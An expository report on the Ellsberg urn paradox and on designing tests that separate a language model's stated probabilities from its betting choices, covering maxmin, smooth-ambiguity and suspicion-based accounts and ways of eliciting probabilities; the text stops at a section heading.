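# Stated Probabilities and Betting Choices in Tests of Ambiguity Aversion in Language Models

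## The unknown urn, and why a bet does not reveal a belief

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which the chooser is not given probabilities. A bet on a fair coin has a known chance of winning, while a bet on a match in a sport the bettor has never watched does not. Many people prefer the coin even when they cannot say that the match offers worse odds. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion and have studied it for more than sixty years because the standard theory of rational choice does not allow for it.

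Researchers now offer language models the same kind of choice. A model may turn down an uncertain bet because it assigns a low probability to winning or because it avoids unknown odds, and its answer is the same in both cases. It therefore helps to measure both the stated probability, which is the number a model gives when asked how likely an event is, and the choice it makes when offered a bet on that event, since the two may disagree.

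### Ellsberg's two urns

The standard test goes back to 1961, when Ellsberg asked readers of *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* to imagine two urns. In a smaller version with the same structure, the known urn holds 25 red balls and 25 black ones. The unknown urn holds 50 balls, each red or black, but the chooser isn't told how many there are of each. The chooser bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $30 if the ball is that colour and nothing otherwise. The chooser must say which urn they would draw from if betting on red, and which if betting on black.

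Ellsberg's own urns held 100 balls each, and the prize was $100. He asked whether people preferred one colour to the other within an urn, and typically they did not. Yet most preferred the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. Some were indifferent between the urns, and a small minority preferred the unknown urn for both bets. Ellsberg collected these answers informally from colleagues and seminar audiences, but experimenters have since confirmed the majority pattern many times (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*).

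According to Ellsberg, the urns differ in the quality of the chooser's information, which depends on its amount, reliability and consistency. He distinguished a person's estimate of how likely an event is from how much they trust that estimate. Someone can give red a probability of 0.5 in both urns, in one case after counting the balls and in the other because nothing favours either colour, and trust the first estimate much more than the second.

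### One refused bet, then two

The usual theory of such choices is expected utility. The chooser attaches a value, or utility *u*, to each prize, multiplies it by the probability of winning that prize, adds up the products, and takes the bet with the larger total. Where no probabilities are given, the chooser supplies them. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (Sozzo, 2019) calls these probabilities a prior, which is their usual name. A credence is the degree of belief in one particular event, such as red coming out of the unknown urn.

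Call that credence *p*. The red bet is then worth

- 0.5 × *u*($30) + 0.5 × *u*($0) from the known urn, and
- *p* × *u*($30) + (1 − *p*) × *u*($0) from the unknown urn.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (0.5 − *p*) × (*u*($30) − *u*($0)). The chooser prefers $30 to nothing, so the second bracket is positive and the sign of the difference depends only on *p*. The chooser therefore prefers the known urn exactly when *p* is below 0.5. Risk aversion does not change this, because both bets offer the same two prizes.

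The unknown urn could hold any number of red balls from 0 to 50, and a chooser may have a view on how likely each of these 51 possibilities is. For a single draw, only the expected number of red balls matters. Someone who thinks every mix is equally likely arrives at *p* = 0.5, and so does someone who is certain that the balls are all one colour but has no idea which.

If expected utility applies, a chooser who avoids the unknown urn on a red bet reveals only that *p* is less than 0.5. It could be 0.49 or 0.1. If *p* is 0.4, the red bet pays $12 on average from the unknown urn and $15 from the known one, so avoiding the unknown urn is sensible. This chooser has a pessimistic single prior, meaning one fixed probability distribution that makes the offered bet less likely to win than the known bet, and is not acting on a dislike of ambiguity.

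The black bet separates the two explanations. If the chooser gives red a probability of 0.4, black must have a probability of 0.6, and a black bet on the unknown urn pays $18 on average. Someone who is pessimistic about red should therefore prefer the unknown urn for this bet. If the chooser avoids it again, no single value of *p* can explain both choices, because the red choice requires *p* to be below 0.5 and the black choice requires it to be above 0.5. Sozzo derives the same contradiction for the original urns, where the two preferences require *p* − ½ to be both negative and positive.

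| Urn preferred for red | Urn preferred for black | Single prior that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Unknown | P(red) below 0.5 |
| Unknown | Known | P(red) above 0.5 |
| No preference | No preference | P(red) equal to 0.5 |
| Known | Known | None |
| Unknown | Unknown | None |

Machina and Siniscalchi use "ambiguity aversion" to mean a preference for bets with known probabilities over ambiguous ones. Work on language models needs a slightly stricter definition, because a model offered a single bet on red can prefer the known urn just because it believes red is less likely in the unknown one. In this report, ambiguity aversion means preferring known chances to unknown ones for some reason other than believing the unknown ones are worse.

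The contradiction holds only under certain conditions, and an experiment can easily fail to meet them.

First, the preferences have to be strict. A chooser with *p* at exactly 0.5 has no reason to favour either urn and may pick the known one both times out of habit, which breaks no rule. Sozzo describes a questionnaire in which 158 of 200 people took the known urn on both colours, but the form had no option for indifference, so the count does not separate strict preferences from broken ties. Making the known urn slightly worse removes the tie. Ellsberg noted that many people still wanted to bet on red from the known urn after he lowered its share of red balls to 49 in 100. In the 50-ball version, the known urn could hold 24 balls of whichever colour the chooser is betting on. Someone who still avoids the unknown urn on both colours would need P(red) and P(black) both below 0.48, but they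 must add up to 1.

Second, the prior has to stay fixed from one question to the next. The argument does not apply to a chooser who suspects that whichever colour they bet on is less likely to be drawn, because their prior changes with the bet. Ellsberg expected subjects to suspect that the experimenter had rigged the urn.

Ellsberg tried to rule out carelessness as the explanation for this pattern by showing people the axioms they had violated and inviting them to reconsider. Some changed their choices, but others kept them, including Leonard Savage, the statistician who had written the axioms.

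Ellsberg called the attitude of people who avoid the unknown urn "conservatism, not pessimism". The abstract that the RAND Corporation, his employer, published with the paper describes people who act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, "without actually expecting the worst", in Ellsberg's words. On this view, their estimate stays at 0.5 and they apply caution only when they choose. The urn choices cannot confirm this claim about belief. They rule out every fixed single prior, but they do not establish that the chooser's credence is 0.5, or that the chooser has a credence at all.

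### A second measurement

Economists came to rely on bets because they assumed that an observer can see only what people choose, as Eichberger and Pirner (2018) describe in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space*. Savage proved that if someone's choices obey certain axioms, an observer can infer a unique set of probabilities from them. The method fails when the choices break the axioms, as the two refusals do.

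An older version of the method has the same weakness. The philosopher Frank Ramsey measured degrees of belief by the odds at which a person would bet, and Machina and Siniscalchi point out that he had to assume the person was maximizing expected utility. Choices between the urns put that assumption in doubt. Ellsberg concluded that no observer could infer probabilities from such choices "unless quite different operations for measuring probability were devised".

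Asking people what they believe is one such operation. In *Ellsberg 1961*, Moscati (2024) contrasts the preference-based approach with a direct one, which takes a person's beliefs as the starting point. A minority of economists have always favored the direct approach, and Ellsberg himself eventually accepted it. In the urn task, if a chooser avoids the unknown urn when betting on red, pessimism could explain the choice if the chooser says that red has probability 0.3, but is much less plausible if the chooser says 0.5.

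But it looks weaker only to the extent that the number can be trusted. The direct approach, as Moscati describes it, assumes that people hold beliefs before and apart from their preferences, and that they can find those beliefs by introspection. Both assumptions are questionable for people, and they have even less support for a language model. An answer of 0.5 might report a credence that also governs the model's bets, or it might equally be a stock reply to any question with two symmetrical outcomes, unconnected to how the model bets. The urn problem is a textbook example, so a model may well have met both the number and the typical human choice in its training text, and could reproduce each when asked.

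Even a sincere 0.5 does not show whether a person uses probabilities to choose between bets. Ellsberg observed that indifference between betting on red and betting on black implies equal probabilities only if the person assigns probabilities to them at all. Someone who compares only the worst outcome of each bet would also be indifferent, because the worst outcomes are the same.

Some checks on stated probabilities are easy to run. The probabilities of red and black should add up to 1, the figure for the known urn should be 0.5, and rewording the question should not change the answers much. If the answers fail these checks, they are poor evidence of anything. Passing shows that they are coherent, which is necessary but far from sufficient for reading them as credences.

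### Putting the urns to a language model

An ambiguity probe of a language model starts with a prompt containing a description of the urns and the prize, followed by one question. The prompt fixes the colour of the bet because a chooser who could pick the colour could remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin. Betting on red after heads and black after tails wins with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of drawing red, and this equals 0.5 whatever the urn contains. Ellsberg prevented this by never letting people choose both the colour and the urn.

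The experimenter then sends the same prompt many times, because a language model usually picks its words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, and one answer may not be typical. In *From Insurance to Urns*, Helzner (2026) gave urn gambles to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude, in 100 decision problems at each of five temperatures. Every problem appeared three times with the options in a different order, in case a model favoured whatever came first or last. That made 1,500 answers per model. Helzner says that the study does not test ambiguity aversion, because the analysis assumes a single probability for every outcome, including the ambiguous ones. A test of ambiguity aversion needs a design and an analysis that allow for it, as well as prompts about unknown urns.

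When a model is sampled repeatedly, the two-colour argument applies to the rates at which it chooses the known urn on red and on black, rather than to a single pair of choices. Suppose every run works from a single prior, which may differ from run to run but does not depend on the colour in the question. A run with *p* below 0.5 favours the known urn only on red, and a run with *p* above 0.5 favours it only on black. Ties aside, the two rates therefore cannot add up to more than 100%. If a model takes the known urn in 90% of runs on red and 90% on black, no mixture of single priors can account for it. A habit of choosing the first option could, if the prompt always listed the known urn first, so it matters that the order is shuffled.

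Each question also needs a fresh conversation that contains none of the earlier answers. Otherwise, a model that has just written "0.5" may pick its bet to match, and a model that has just bet may lower its number to explain the bet. Ellsberg took a similar precaution with people by not telling them the full set of gambles in advance, but people still remember the previous question. Fresh conversations can separate a model's answers completely, but the number and the bet then come from different runs, so any disagreement is between two sets of answers rather than within a single train of thought.

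Suppose a model meets all these conditions. In separate contexts, it gives red and black each a 0.5 chance of being drawn from the unknown urn. In other contexts, it bets on the known urn for either colour, regardless of which option comes first and even when the known urn is one ball short of the winning colour. At the stated probabilities, a bet on the unknown urn has an expected value of $15 for either colour, but the model chooses the known urn with the missing ball, where the expected value is $14.40. The stated 0.5 may not be the credence behind its bets, or its credence may shift when it has a bet to lose. The model may also treat the colours as equally likely and still avoid the unknown urn.

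## What theories of choice predict for the stated number and the bet

A chooser can call red and black equally likely and still refuse to bet on the unknown urn for several reasons, only some of which involve an attitude to ambiguity. To tell the reasons apart, an experimenter can ask for two probabilities. With no bet on offer, the experimenter asks for the probability that the ball from the unknown urn is red, P(red). After naming a bet, the experimenter asks for the probability of winning it, P(win). A chooser who distrusts whoever is offering the bet will answer the two questions differently, even for a bet on red, where both seem to concern the same event.

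Theories of choice predict which bets a chooser will take. They predict the probability it will state only if we also assume that it reports the belief the theory attributes to it.

Let the $30 prize have utility 1 and no prize utility 0. The expected utility of a bet is then its chance of winning, so a bet on either colour from the known urn has expected utility 0.5.

### Pessimism and suspicion

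For the chooser with a fixed pessimistic prior, P(red) is 0.4. This chooser learns nothing about the urn from hearing the bet, so P(win) is 0.4 for a bet on red and 0.6 for a bet on black. The chooser therefore avoids the unknown urn only when the bet is on red.

As an example of bet-dependent suspicion, suppose the chooser thinks there is a 16% chance that the experimenter, knowing which colour pays, has left that colour out of the urn, and otherwise considers the colours equally likely. Then P(win) is 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0 = 0.42, whichever colour the bet is on. Before a bet is chosen, there is no paying colour to leave out, so P(red) is 0.5. The chooser avoids the unknown urn for both colours, and is right to do so given these beliefs, because a bet on that urn is worth $12.60 on average, compared with $15 for the known urn.

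The two values of P(win) are coherent even though they add up to only 0.84, because one is for an urn offered to somebody betting on red and the other is for an urn offered to somebody betting on black.

The statistician Joseph Kadane used this kind of belief to defend expected utility as a guide to how people should choose, in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation of the phenomena of Allais and Ellsberg* (1992). Many psychological experiments show people departing from expected utility, but Kadane did not think these threatened it as a guide, since people make mistakes. Ellsberg's urns are more troubling because the choices the theory forbids seem reasonable. Kadane replied that the theory takes expectations over the chooser's own beliefs, which can include the possibility that the person making the offer is acting strategically. If the chooser gives that possibility any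 positive probability, the paradox disappears.

Any positive probability of a rigged urn is enough to favor the known urn only because the known urn is exactly even. If the chance of a rigged urn is *s*, and a rigged urn contains no winning balls, P(win) is 0.5 × (1 − *s*), which is below 0.5 whenever *s* is above zero. If the known urn has fewer winning balls, a chooser needs a stronger suspicion to prefer it. With 24 winning balls out of 50, a 0.48 chance of winning, *s* has to be above 4%. With 20 out of 50, *s* has to be above 20%.

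Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, reviewed the experiments that followed Ellsberg's and concluded that people prefer to bet on events they know more about, even when beliefs are held fixed. This is a persuasive reply to Kadane only if the experiments equated P(win), the chooser's probability of winning, across the two bets. Kadane's chooser already has a P(red) of 0.5 for both urns, so a study that equates only P(red) and finds avoidance is consistent with his defence.

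A better reply uses bets that nobody can rig by choosing the contents of the urn. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, describe one that Yang and Yao devised in 2017. The subject picks either the even urn or the unknown urn, and the experimenter draws two balls from it with replacement. The subject gets one prize if the first ball is white and another if the second is red. If the share of white balls is *w*, the expected number of prizes is *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1, whatever *w* is, so a cheat gains nothing by changing the mix. The even urn also has the most variable payoff, so anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the unknown urn. Between 27% and 52% of subjects, depending on the treatment, went against this prediction. Suspicion about the urn's contents cannot explain their choices, although a subject could still fear that someone will swap the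 urn between draws.

Kadane's defence is harder to dismiss on logical grounds. Kuzmics and colleagues cite Lo's 2000 proof that no single choice can reveal a violation of Savage's axioms unless the observer assumes something about the chooser's preferences. In the urn task, the observer must assume that the chooser's belief about the colours does not change with the bet, but Kadane denies this. An experimenter can at least make the denial less plausible, for example by writing in the prompt that a machine sealed the urn before a coin toss decided which colour pays. A suspicious chooser who believes this should move to a P(win) of 0.5 and have no reason left to avoid the urn.

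### Maxmin expected utility

The other approach changes the theory of choice and leaves the beliefs symmetrical. The best-known example is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) present in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1989. They suggest that someone facing the unknown urn has too little information to settle on one prior, and so considers a set of them. The chooser values each bet at its lowest expected utility across the priors in the set, then takes the bet with the highest value.

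Suppose the set contains every P(red) from 0.3 to 0.7, which corresponds to between 15 and 35 red balls. The worst case is a P(red) of 0.3 for a bet on red and 0.7 for a bet on black, so the chance of winning is 0.3 in both cases. The chooser therefore values each bet at 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the known urn, and avoids the unknown urn on both. No single prior produces these two values, because the chooser uses one end of the range for red and the other end for black.

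Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that choices follow this rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. The two most important concern hedging. Expected utility requires that mixing each of two bets with the same third bet must not reverse the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only where the third bet has the same value however the uncertainty turns out, and so cannot serve as a hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either one. In the urn, the red bet and the black bet are each worth 0.3, but a coin flip between them is worth 0.5, so the mixture is strictly better.

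The theory gives the chooser no single number to report as P(red). The chooser might answer with the range or decline to answer. If the experimenter insists on one number, 0.5 is the natural reply because it is the midpoint of the range and nothing favours either colour, but the theory does not require it. The same is true of P(win). The chooser might also report 0.3, the figure it used to value the bet.

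The theory also leaves open where the range comes from. The chooser knows only that the urn holds between 0 and 50 red balls. Taken literally, this makes the worst-case chance of winning either bet 0, so the chooser would prefer a known urn with a single winning ball. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 must therefore involve some judgment about which mixes to consider. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, object that the range combines what the chooser believes with how cautious the chooser is. If one chooser acts on a wider range than another, the first may have less information, or may have the same information and dislike ambiguity more.

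### The smooth model

The theory that Klibanoff and colleagues published in *Econometrica* in 2005 separates belief from caution and uses two levels of probability. The chooser considers several possible compositions of the urn and assigns each a probability of being the true one. It calculates the bet's expected utility under each composition, applies an attitude function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values, weighting each by the probability of its composition. If φ is a straight line, this reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as it rises, so that a gain counts for less than an equal loss, the chooser dislikes having its chance of winning depend on which composition is true.

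Take two compositions, 0.3 red and 0.7 red, that the chooser thinks equally likely, and let φ be the square root. The red bet from the unknown urn is worth

½ × √0.3 + ½ × √0.7 ≈ 0.692,

and from the known urn it is worth √0.5 ≈ 0.707. The black bet gives the same two figures, because swapping the colours swaps 0.3 and 0.7. The chooser avoids the unknown urn on both.

Squaring 0.692 turns it back into a chance of winning, about 0.479. This is the matching probability, the known chance of the prize that the chooser would value equally with the uncertain bet. Experimenters can find it by varying the known urn. It is so close to 0.5 that this chooser would only barely prefer a known urn one ball short, at 0.48, to the uncertain bet, and would refuse a known urn two balls short.

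Asked for P(red), the chooser averages the two compositions and answers ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5. P(win) is 0.5 for either colour, since the bet doesn't affect the urn. The choice here differs from what the stated number alone would predict, though the chooser is neither mistaken nor insincere. Klibanoff and colleagues describe a decision maker whose best guess of a chance is 20%, but who considers this "far less informed a guess" than a 20% chance in a lottery with known odds and so acts more cautiously. Ellsberg had described much the same attitude when he distinguished an estimate from the trust placed in it.

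A more sharply curved φ lowers the matching probability. With φ(*x*) = −1/*x* it falls to 0.42, and as the curvature grows without limit it approaches 0.3, the maxmin value. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin, with the set of priors held fixed, as the extreme case of their theory. The suspicious chooser also arrived at 0.42, by thinking that someone might have rigged the urn, so precise measurement of the bets would not distinguish these two choosers.

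Economists have disputed how secure the separation of belief from attitude is. Klibanoff and colleagues relied partly on preferences over special bets that pay according to which composition of the urn is true. In 2010 Larry Epstein proposed Ellsberg-style thought experiments that he considered a problem for the theory. Klibanoff and colleagues argued in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model: A Reply* that the theory handles them naturally and that the separation stands. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the theory's formula from preferences over more ordinary bets. They studied the case in which the chooser thinks data could in principle reveal the true probabilities. This case suits an urn well because anyone could empty it and count the contents.

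Kuzmics and colleagues' own experiment produced a result that is harder for both maxmin and the smooth model to explain. The known urn held 49 white balls and 51 red, and the unknown urn held 100 balls, each green or yellow. Subjects could bet $10 on white from the known urn, or on green or yellow from the unknown urn. Before the bet, the experimenter would draw two balls from the unknown urn, replacing each, and subjects had to say in advance how they would bet after each of the four possible results.

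Drawing green then yellow is as likely as drawing yellow then green, whatever the urn contains. So when the two draws differ, a subject who plans to bet on green after one order and yellow after the other will win half the time, while a bet on white wins 49% of the time. Yet 17 of the 27 subjects planned to bet on white after both orders. With one further case, 18 subjects chose a plan that some other plan would beat for every urn containing both colours. Neither maxmin nor the smooth model allows such a choice, and no belief about the urn's contents, however suspicious, justifies it.

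The sample was only 27 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of such plans runs from 46% to 83%. Still, 15 of the 17 said they would also have bet on white without the preliminary draws, which suggests that they were choosing the same way people do in Ellsberg's original task. They may have considered each bet on its own and missed how the bets combined. If so, theories in which people evaluate the whole plan at once assume more sophisticated reasoning than people use in the behaviour those theories were meant to explain.

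### The two-stage model

One psychological theory uses the stated number to predict the choice. In *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Tversky (1998) propose that the chooser first judges how probable the event is, then weights that judgment in the same way as a known chance. *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty*, which develops a similar theory, describes how people usually overweight small probabilities and underweight medium and large ones. A judged probability of 0.5, for example, might get a weight of 0.42.

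The chooser says 0.5 for P(red) and for P(win) on either colour, and values the unknown urn at 0.42 for both bets. The original theory applies the same weighting to the known urn's 0.5 and also gets 0.42, so the two urns tie and the chooser has no reason to avoid the unknown one. Underweighting explains why someone might undervalue both urns, but not why they prefer one of them.

The theory predicts avoidance only if the weight given to a probability depends on its source, with 0.5 counting for less when it comes from the unknown urn. Economists express this with a separate weighting function for each source, called a source function. If known chances keep their face value while the unknown 0.5 gets a weight of 0.42, the chooser avoids the unknown urn on both colours and has a matching probability of 0.42. Unlike the suspicious chooser, who has the same matching probability, this chooser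 sincerely puts the chance of winning at 0.5.

### Ties and textbook answers

An indifferent chooser who always breaks ties towards the known urn also produces the whole pattern. In a language model, the cause could be as slight as a tendency to pick the option with more numbers in its description. Shuffling the order of the options does not remove this effect, but making the known urn slightly worse should, which is why Kuzmics and colleagues put 49 white balls in theirs.

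Repeating a textbook answer needs even less. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe the puzzle in half a page, including people's indifference between the colours and their preference for the known urn. Such accounts are common, and even the course notes of Vansteenberghe (2026), *Quantitative methods in finance*, include a section on the Ellsberg paradox. A language model that had learned the story could repeat both the 0.5 and the preference for the known urn without any connection between the two answers.

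This account makes no firm prediction when the numbers change. Ellsberg discussed a known urn with 49 red balls, so a language model could also have learned the response to a slightly worse urn. A larger change is a better test, such as a known urn with only 10 winning balls out of 50, a chance of 0.2. With the numbers used above, the pessimist, the suspicious chooser and the maxmin, smooth and two-stage choosers would all switch to the unknown urn. A language model that still picks the known urn is probably either following the story or choosing by a fixed habit unrelated to the odds.

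### Comparing the predictions

The table assumes that each chooser reports its belief accurately. The last column is for a known urn in which 24 of the 50 balls are whichever colour the chooser is betting on. Where a cell has two entries, the first is for the bet on red.

| Account | P(red) | P(win) | Choice, even known urn | Choice, known urn one ball short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pessimistic prior | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | Known / unknown | Known / unknown |
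| Bet-dependent suspicion | 0.5 | 0.42 / 0.42 | Known / known | Known / known |
| Maxmin, range 0.3 to 0.7 | The range, or 0.5 if pressed | The range, or 0.5 if pressed | Known / known | Known / known |
| Smooth model, square root | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Known / known | Known / known, narrowly |
| Two-stage, same weights for both urns | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Tie / tie | Unknown / unknown |
| Two-stage, lower weight for the unknown urn | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Known / known | Known / known |
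| Indifference, ties go to the known urn | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Known / known | Unknown / unknown |
| Textbook answer | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Known / known | No firm prediction |

Suppose a language model says that P(red) is 0.5 and avoids the unknown urn when betting on red. This counts against the theory that the model has a fixed pessimistic prior and reports it accurately. It also counts against the two-stage theory with equal weights, unless ties go to the known urn. It doesn't count against any other theory in the table. The combination therefore doesn't prove ambiguity aversion, because it doesn't rule out suspicion, tie-breaking or repetition.

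P(red) adds even less if the researcher has also tested a bet on black, because a strict preference for the known urn on both colours rules out every fixed prior, whether or not the model reports its belief accurately. P(red) is most useful in studies that offer only one bet, but those are also the studies whose conclusions a misreported belief distorts most. A language model that expects 20 red balls but says 0.5 out of habit would look just like one that dislikes ambiguity.

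Among choosers who avoid both colours and report their beliefs accurately, only the suspicious one states a P(win) below 0.5 for both bets, so P(win) can distinguish this chooser from the others when the bets cannot. This requires P(win) for both colours, or for one colour together with P(red), because a P(win) of 0.42 for red alone could also come from a pessimist who expects 21 red balls.

When asked for its chance of winning, a maxmin chooser may give its worst case, which is 0.3 for both bets. It would then look like a suspicious chooser. Telling the chooser that a coin picked the paying colour after the urn was sealed should help tell the two apart, because this removes the grounds for suspicion without narrowing the range of possible mixes. The suspicious chooser's figure should rise to 0.5, while the maxmin chooser's worst case stays at 0.3.

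A P(win) of 0.5 is weaker evidence of what a language model believes than a P(win) of 0.42. A model is unlikely to produce 0.42 by rote, but 0.5 is the stock answer, so either a suspicious or an indifferent model could give it.

The three remaining theories, maxmin, the smooth model and the two-stage theory with unequal weights, can give identical answers throughout the table. An experimenter can separate them by changing what the chooser knows about the mix while keeping the colours symmetrical. If the prompt states that the balls are all red or all black, with equal probability, P(red) is still 0.5. The smooth chooser with the square-root function then values either bet at ½ × √0 + ½ × √1 = 0.5, so its matching probability falls from 0.479 to 0.25. A two-stage chooser whose judgment is still 0.5 should stay at 0.42, unless the new description makes it treat the urn as a different source.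 A maxmin chooser who takes the stated odds at face value has a single prior of 0.5 and should stop avoiding the urn. If the prompt leaves out the odds and the maxmin chooser considers every prior from 0 to 1, it values the bet at zero.

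## Asking a model for its probability

The predictions for P(red) and P(win) assume that the chooser reports its belief accurately. A language model's stated probability can change with the wording of the question and the form of the answer, so an experimenter has to choose both before comparing that probability with a bet.

Each prompt can start with the same description: "An urn holds 50 balls. Each ball is red or black, but you do not know how many there are of each. Someone will draw one ball at random." The prompt then ends with one question.

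- For P(red): "What is the probability that the ball is red?"
- For P(black): "What is the probability that the ball is black?"
- For P(win) on a red bet: "You hold a ticket that pays $30 if the ball is red and nothing if it is black. What is the probability that your ticket wins?"

The ticket question specifies the bet but doesn't include the known urn as an alternative, so the model doesn't have to justify a choice between urns.

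### Forms of answer

The simplest instruction is to answer with one number between 0 and 1. An experimenter can compare this point estimate directly with the odds at which the model bets. But the instruction requires a single number even from a maxmin chooser, which has a range of probabilities.

Asking for a range avoids this, though the wording is easy to get wrong. Anyone who has read the description can answer "What share of the balls could be red?" with "0 to 1". "What are the lowest and highest probabilities of drawing red that you consider reasonable?" comes closer to the range used in maxmin theory. Even then, a smooth chooser that thinks the share of red balls is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 might answer "0.3 to 0.7", although its probability of drawing red on a single draw is 0.5. A range therefore doesn't show that the chooser lacks a single probability.

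A verbal scale offers phrases such as "unlikely", and a choice among intervals offers bands of numbers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, where they asked models how confident they were in their answers to factual questions. Their scale had ten ordered classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering 0.1. On an urn question, a model whose probability was exactly 0.5 would have to lean one way, because 0.5 falls on the border between two classes. A middle band from 0.45 to 0.55 fixes that. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 would be too wide, because it would include both the suspicious chooser's 0.42 and everyone else's 0.5.

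Sending the same question many times, in fresh conversations, gives a distribution of answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that repeated answers varied most for events that the models judged moderately likely and less towards either end of the scale, as people's answers do. This spread may not measure the model's uncertainty about the urn. It depends partly on the temperature setting, and if half the runs give 0.3 and half give 0.7, each run may have involved only one of those values. If answers about the known urn vary just as widely, the variation has little to do with ambiguity.

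Instead of asking for a written number, an experimenter with access to token probabilities can measure how likely the model is to begin its answer with "yes" when asked whether the ball is red. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared this measure with written probabilities in Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with its reasoning mode off. They took 160 items, each with three possible labels, and asked whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 when read from the first token and 0.122 when the model wrote them out. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the first-token probability was higher for "no" than for "yes" on both the statement and its negation.

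This may be because "no" can also mean "I can't confirm that", so a model that considers red and black equally likely might answer "no" to both. A written number seems the safer measure for the urn, although Kumaran and colleagues concluded that written confidence and token probabilities each capture only part of what a model represents internally.

### What 0.5 can mean

If the model writes 0.5 for red, it may be because the description treats the two colours alike, in which case 0.5 is a probability in the ordinary sense. The number may instead be the midpoint of all possible shares of red, from 0 to 1. Or it may stand for "I don't know", and the model has no probability to report. In that last case, refusing to bet on the unknown urn doesn't conflict with any belief, because the 0.5 wasn't a statement of belief.

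Survey researchers ran into this problem with people. Several surveys asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and got suspiciously many answers of 50%. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that the excess appeared when people had to come up with their own number and disappeared when the response scale listed explicit options. They concluded that open-ended questions lead some people to write 50% for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea.

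The effect is sizable. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chance of living or dying in the next ten years. Exactly 50% was a common answer, given by 17.5% of respondents to the question about surviving and 16.4% to the question about dying, although the average judged chance of survival was around 76%. The researchers also asked people whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. An experimenter can ask a model the same follow-up question, but the reply also needs checking.

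In these surveys, the excess was visible because 50% was an implausible answer for most respondents. In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) could even study how to redistribute the excess over other values. With two colours in an urn, an excess can't be seen, because 0.5 is also the answer implied by symmetry. A language model has learned from text in which people use "fifty-fifty" both ways, so it could easily have picked up both.

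### Changing the urn

Adding P(red) and P(black) doesn't distinguish the three meanings, because each gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The sum does reveal a chooser that reports its worst case for both colours, such as 0.3 and 0.3. To tell the three apart, the experimenter has to change the urn so that the meanings give different numbers.

| What the prompt says about the 50 balls | Symmetry | Midpoint of the possible range | "I don't know" |
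|---|---|---|---|
| Red or black | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red, black or yellow | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red or black, at least 10 red | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With three colours, symmetry gives each colour a probability of 1/3. The share of red balls can still be anything from 0 to 1, so the midpoint is still 0.5, but a model that answers 0.5 for all three colours gives probabilities that add up to 1.5. If there are two colours and the prompt says that at least 10 of the 50 balls are red, symmetry applies only to the other 40. The expected number of red balls is then 10 + 20 = 30, which is also the midpoint between 10 and 50, so the probability of red is 0.6. A model that still answers 0.5 is probably giving a stock reply.

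The table assumes that a maxmin chooser considers the widest range of shares the prompt allows. A maxmin chooser who considers only shares of red close to a third would report about a third in the three-colour urn, as would someone relying on symmetry.

People's probabilities for three options tend to add up to more than 1 even when they are not defaulting to "fifty-fifty". Li and colleagues explain that support theory, a psychological account of probability judgment, predicts a total of about 1 for an event and its complement, but a higher total for three or more exclusive possibilities. They found this pattern in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When they asked about its three labels one at a time, the answers summed to 1.14 on average. A total slightly above 1 in the three-colour urn could therefore reflect this general tendency, whereas a total near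 1.5 suggests that the model is defaulting to 0.5.

Another check is to tell the model that ten balls were drawn from the two-colour urn, with replacement, and eight were red. A chooser who began by treating every mix as equally likely should put the probability of red at (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. The smooth chooser who considered only 0.3 red and 0.7 red should become almost certain of the second and answer just under 0.70. Someone who was already sure that the urn was half red would stay at 0.5, and so would a model repeating a stock answer. The known urn serves as a control, because ten draws from it should not change the answer.

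That control could fail. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that language models given flips of a biased coin broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, but that the flips outweighed explicit statements about the bias. After the draws, such a model might move away from 0.5 even for an urn described as half red. The change in its answer for the unknown urn would then be poor evidence of its prior.

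Reasoning creates a different difficulty, because a model may work out the right probability without using it to choose a bet. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior, the chances of each experimental result, and a series of results in an invented protein-classification task. Five models did badly with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the three that supported it came close to the exact answers in the version of the task with a simple solution. A reasoning model can probably work out 0.75 for the urn as well, but that answer would show only that it can solve the exercise.

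### Tests of the probability axioms
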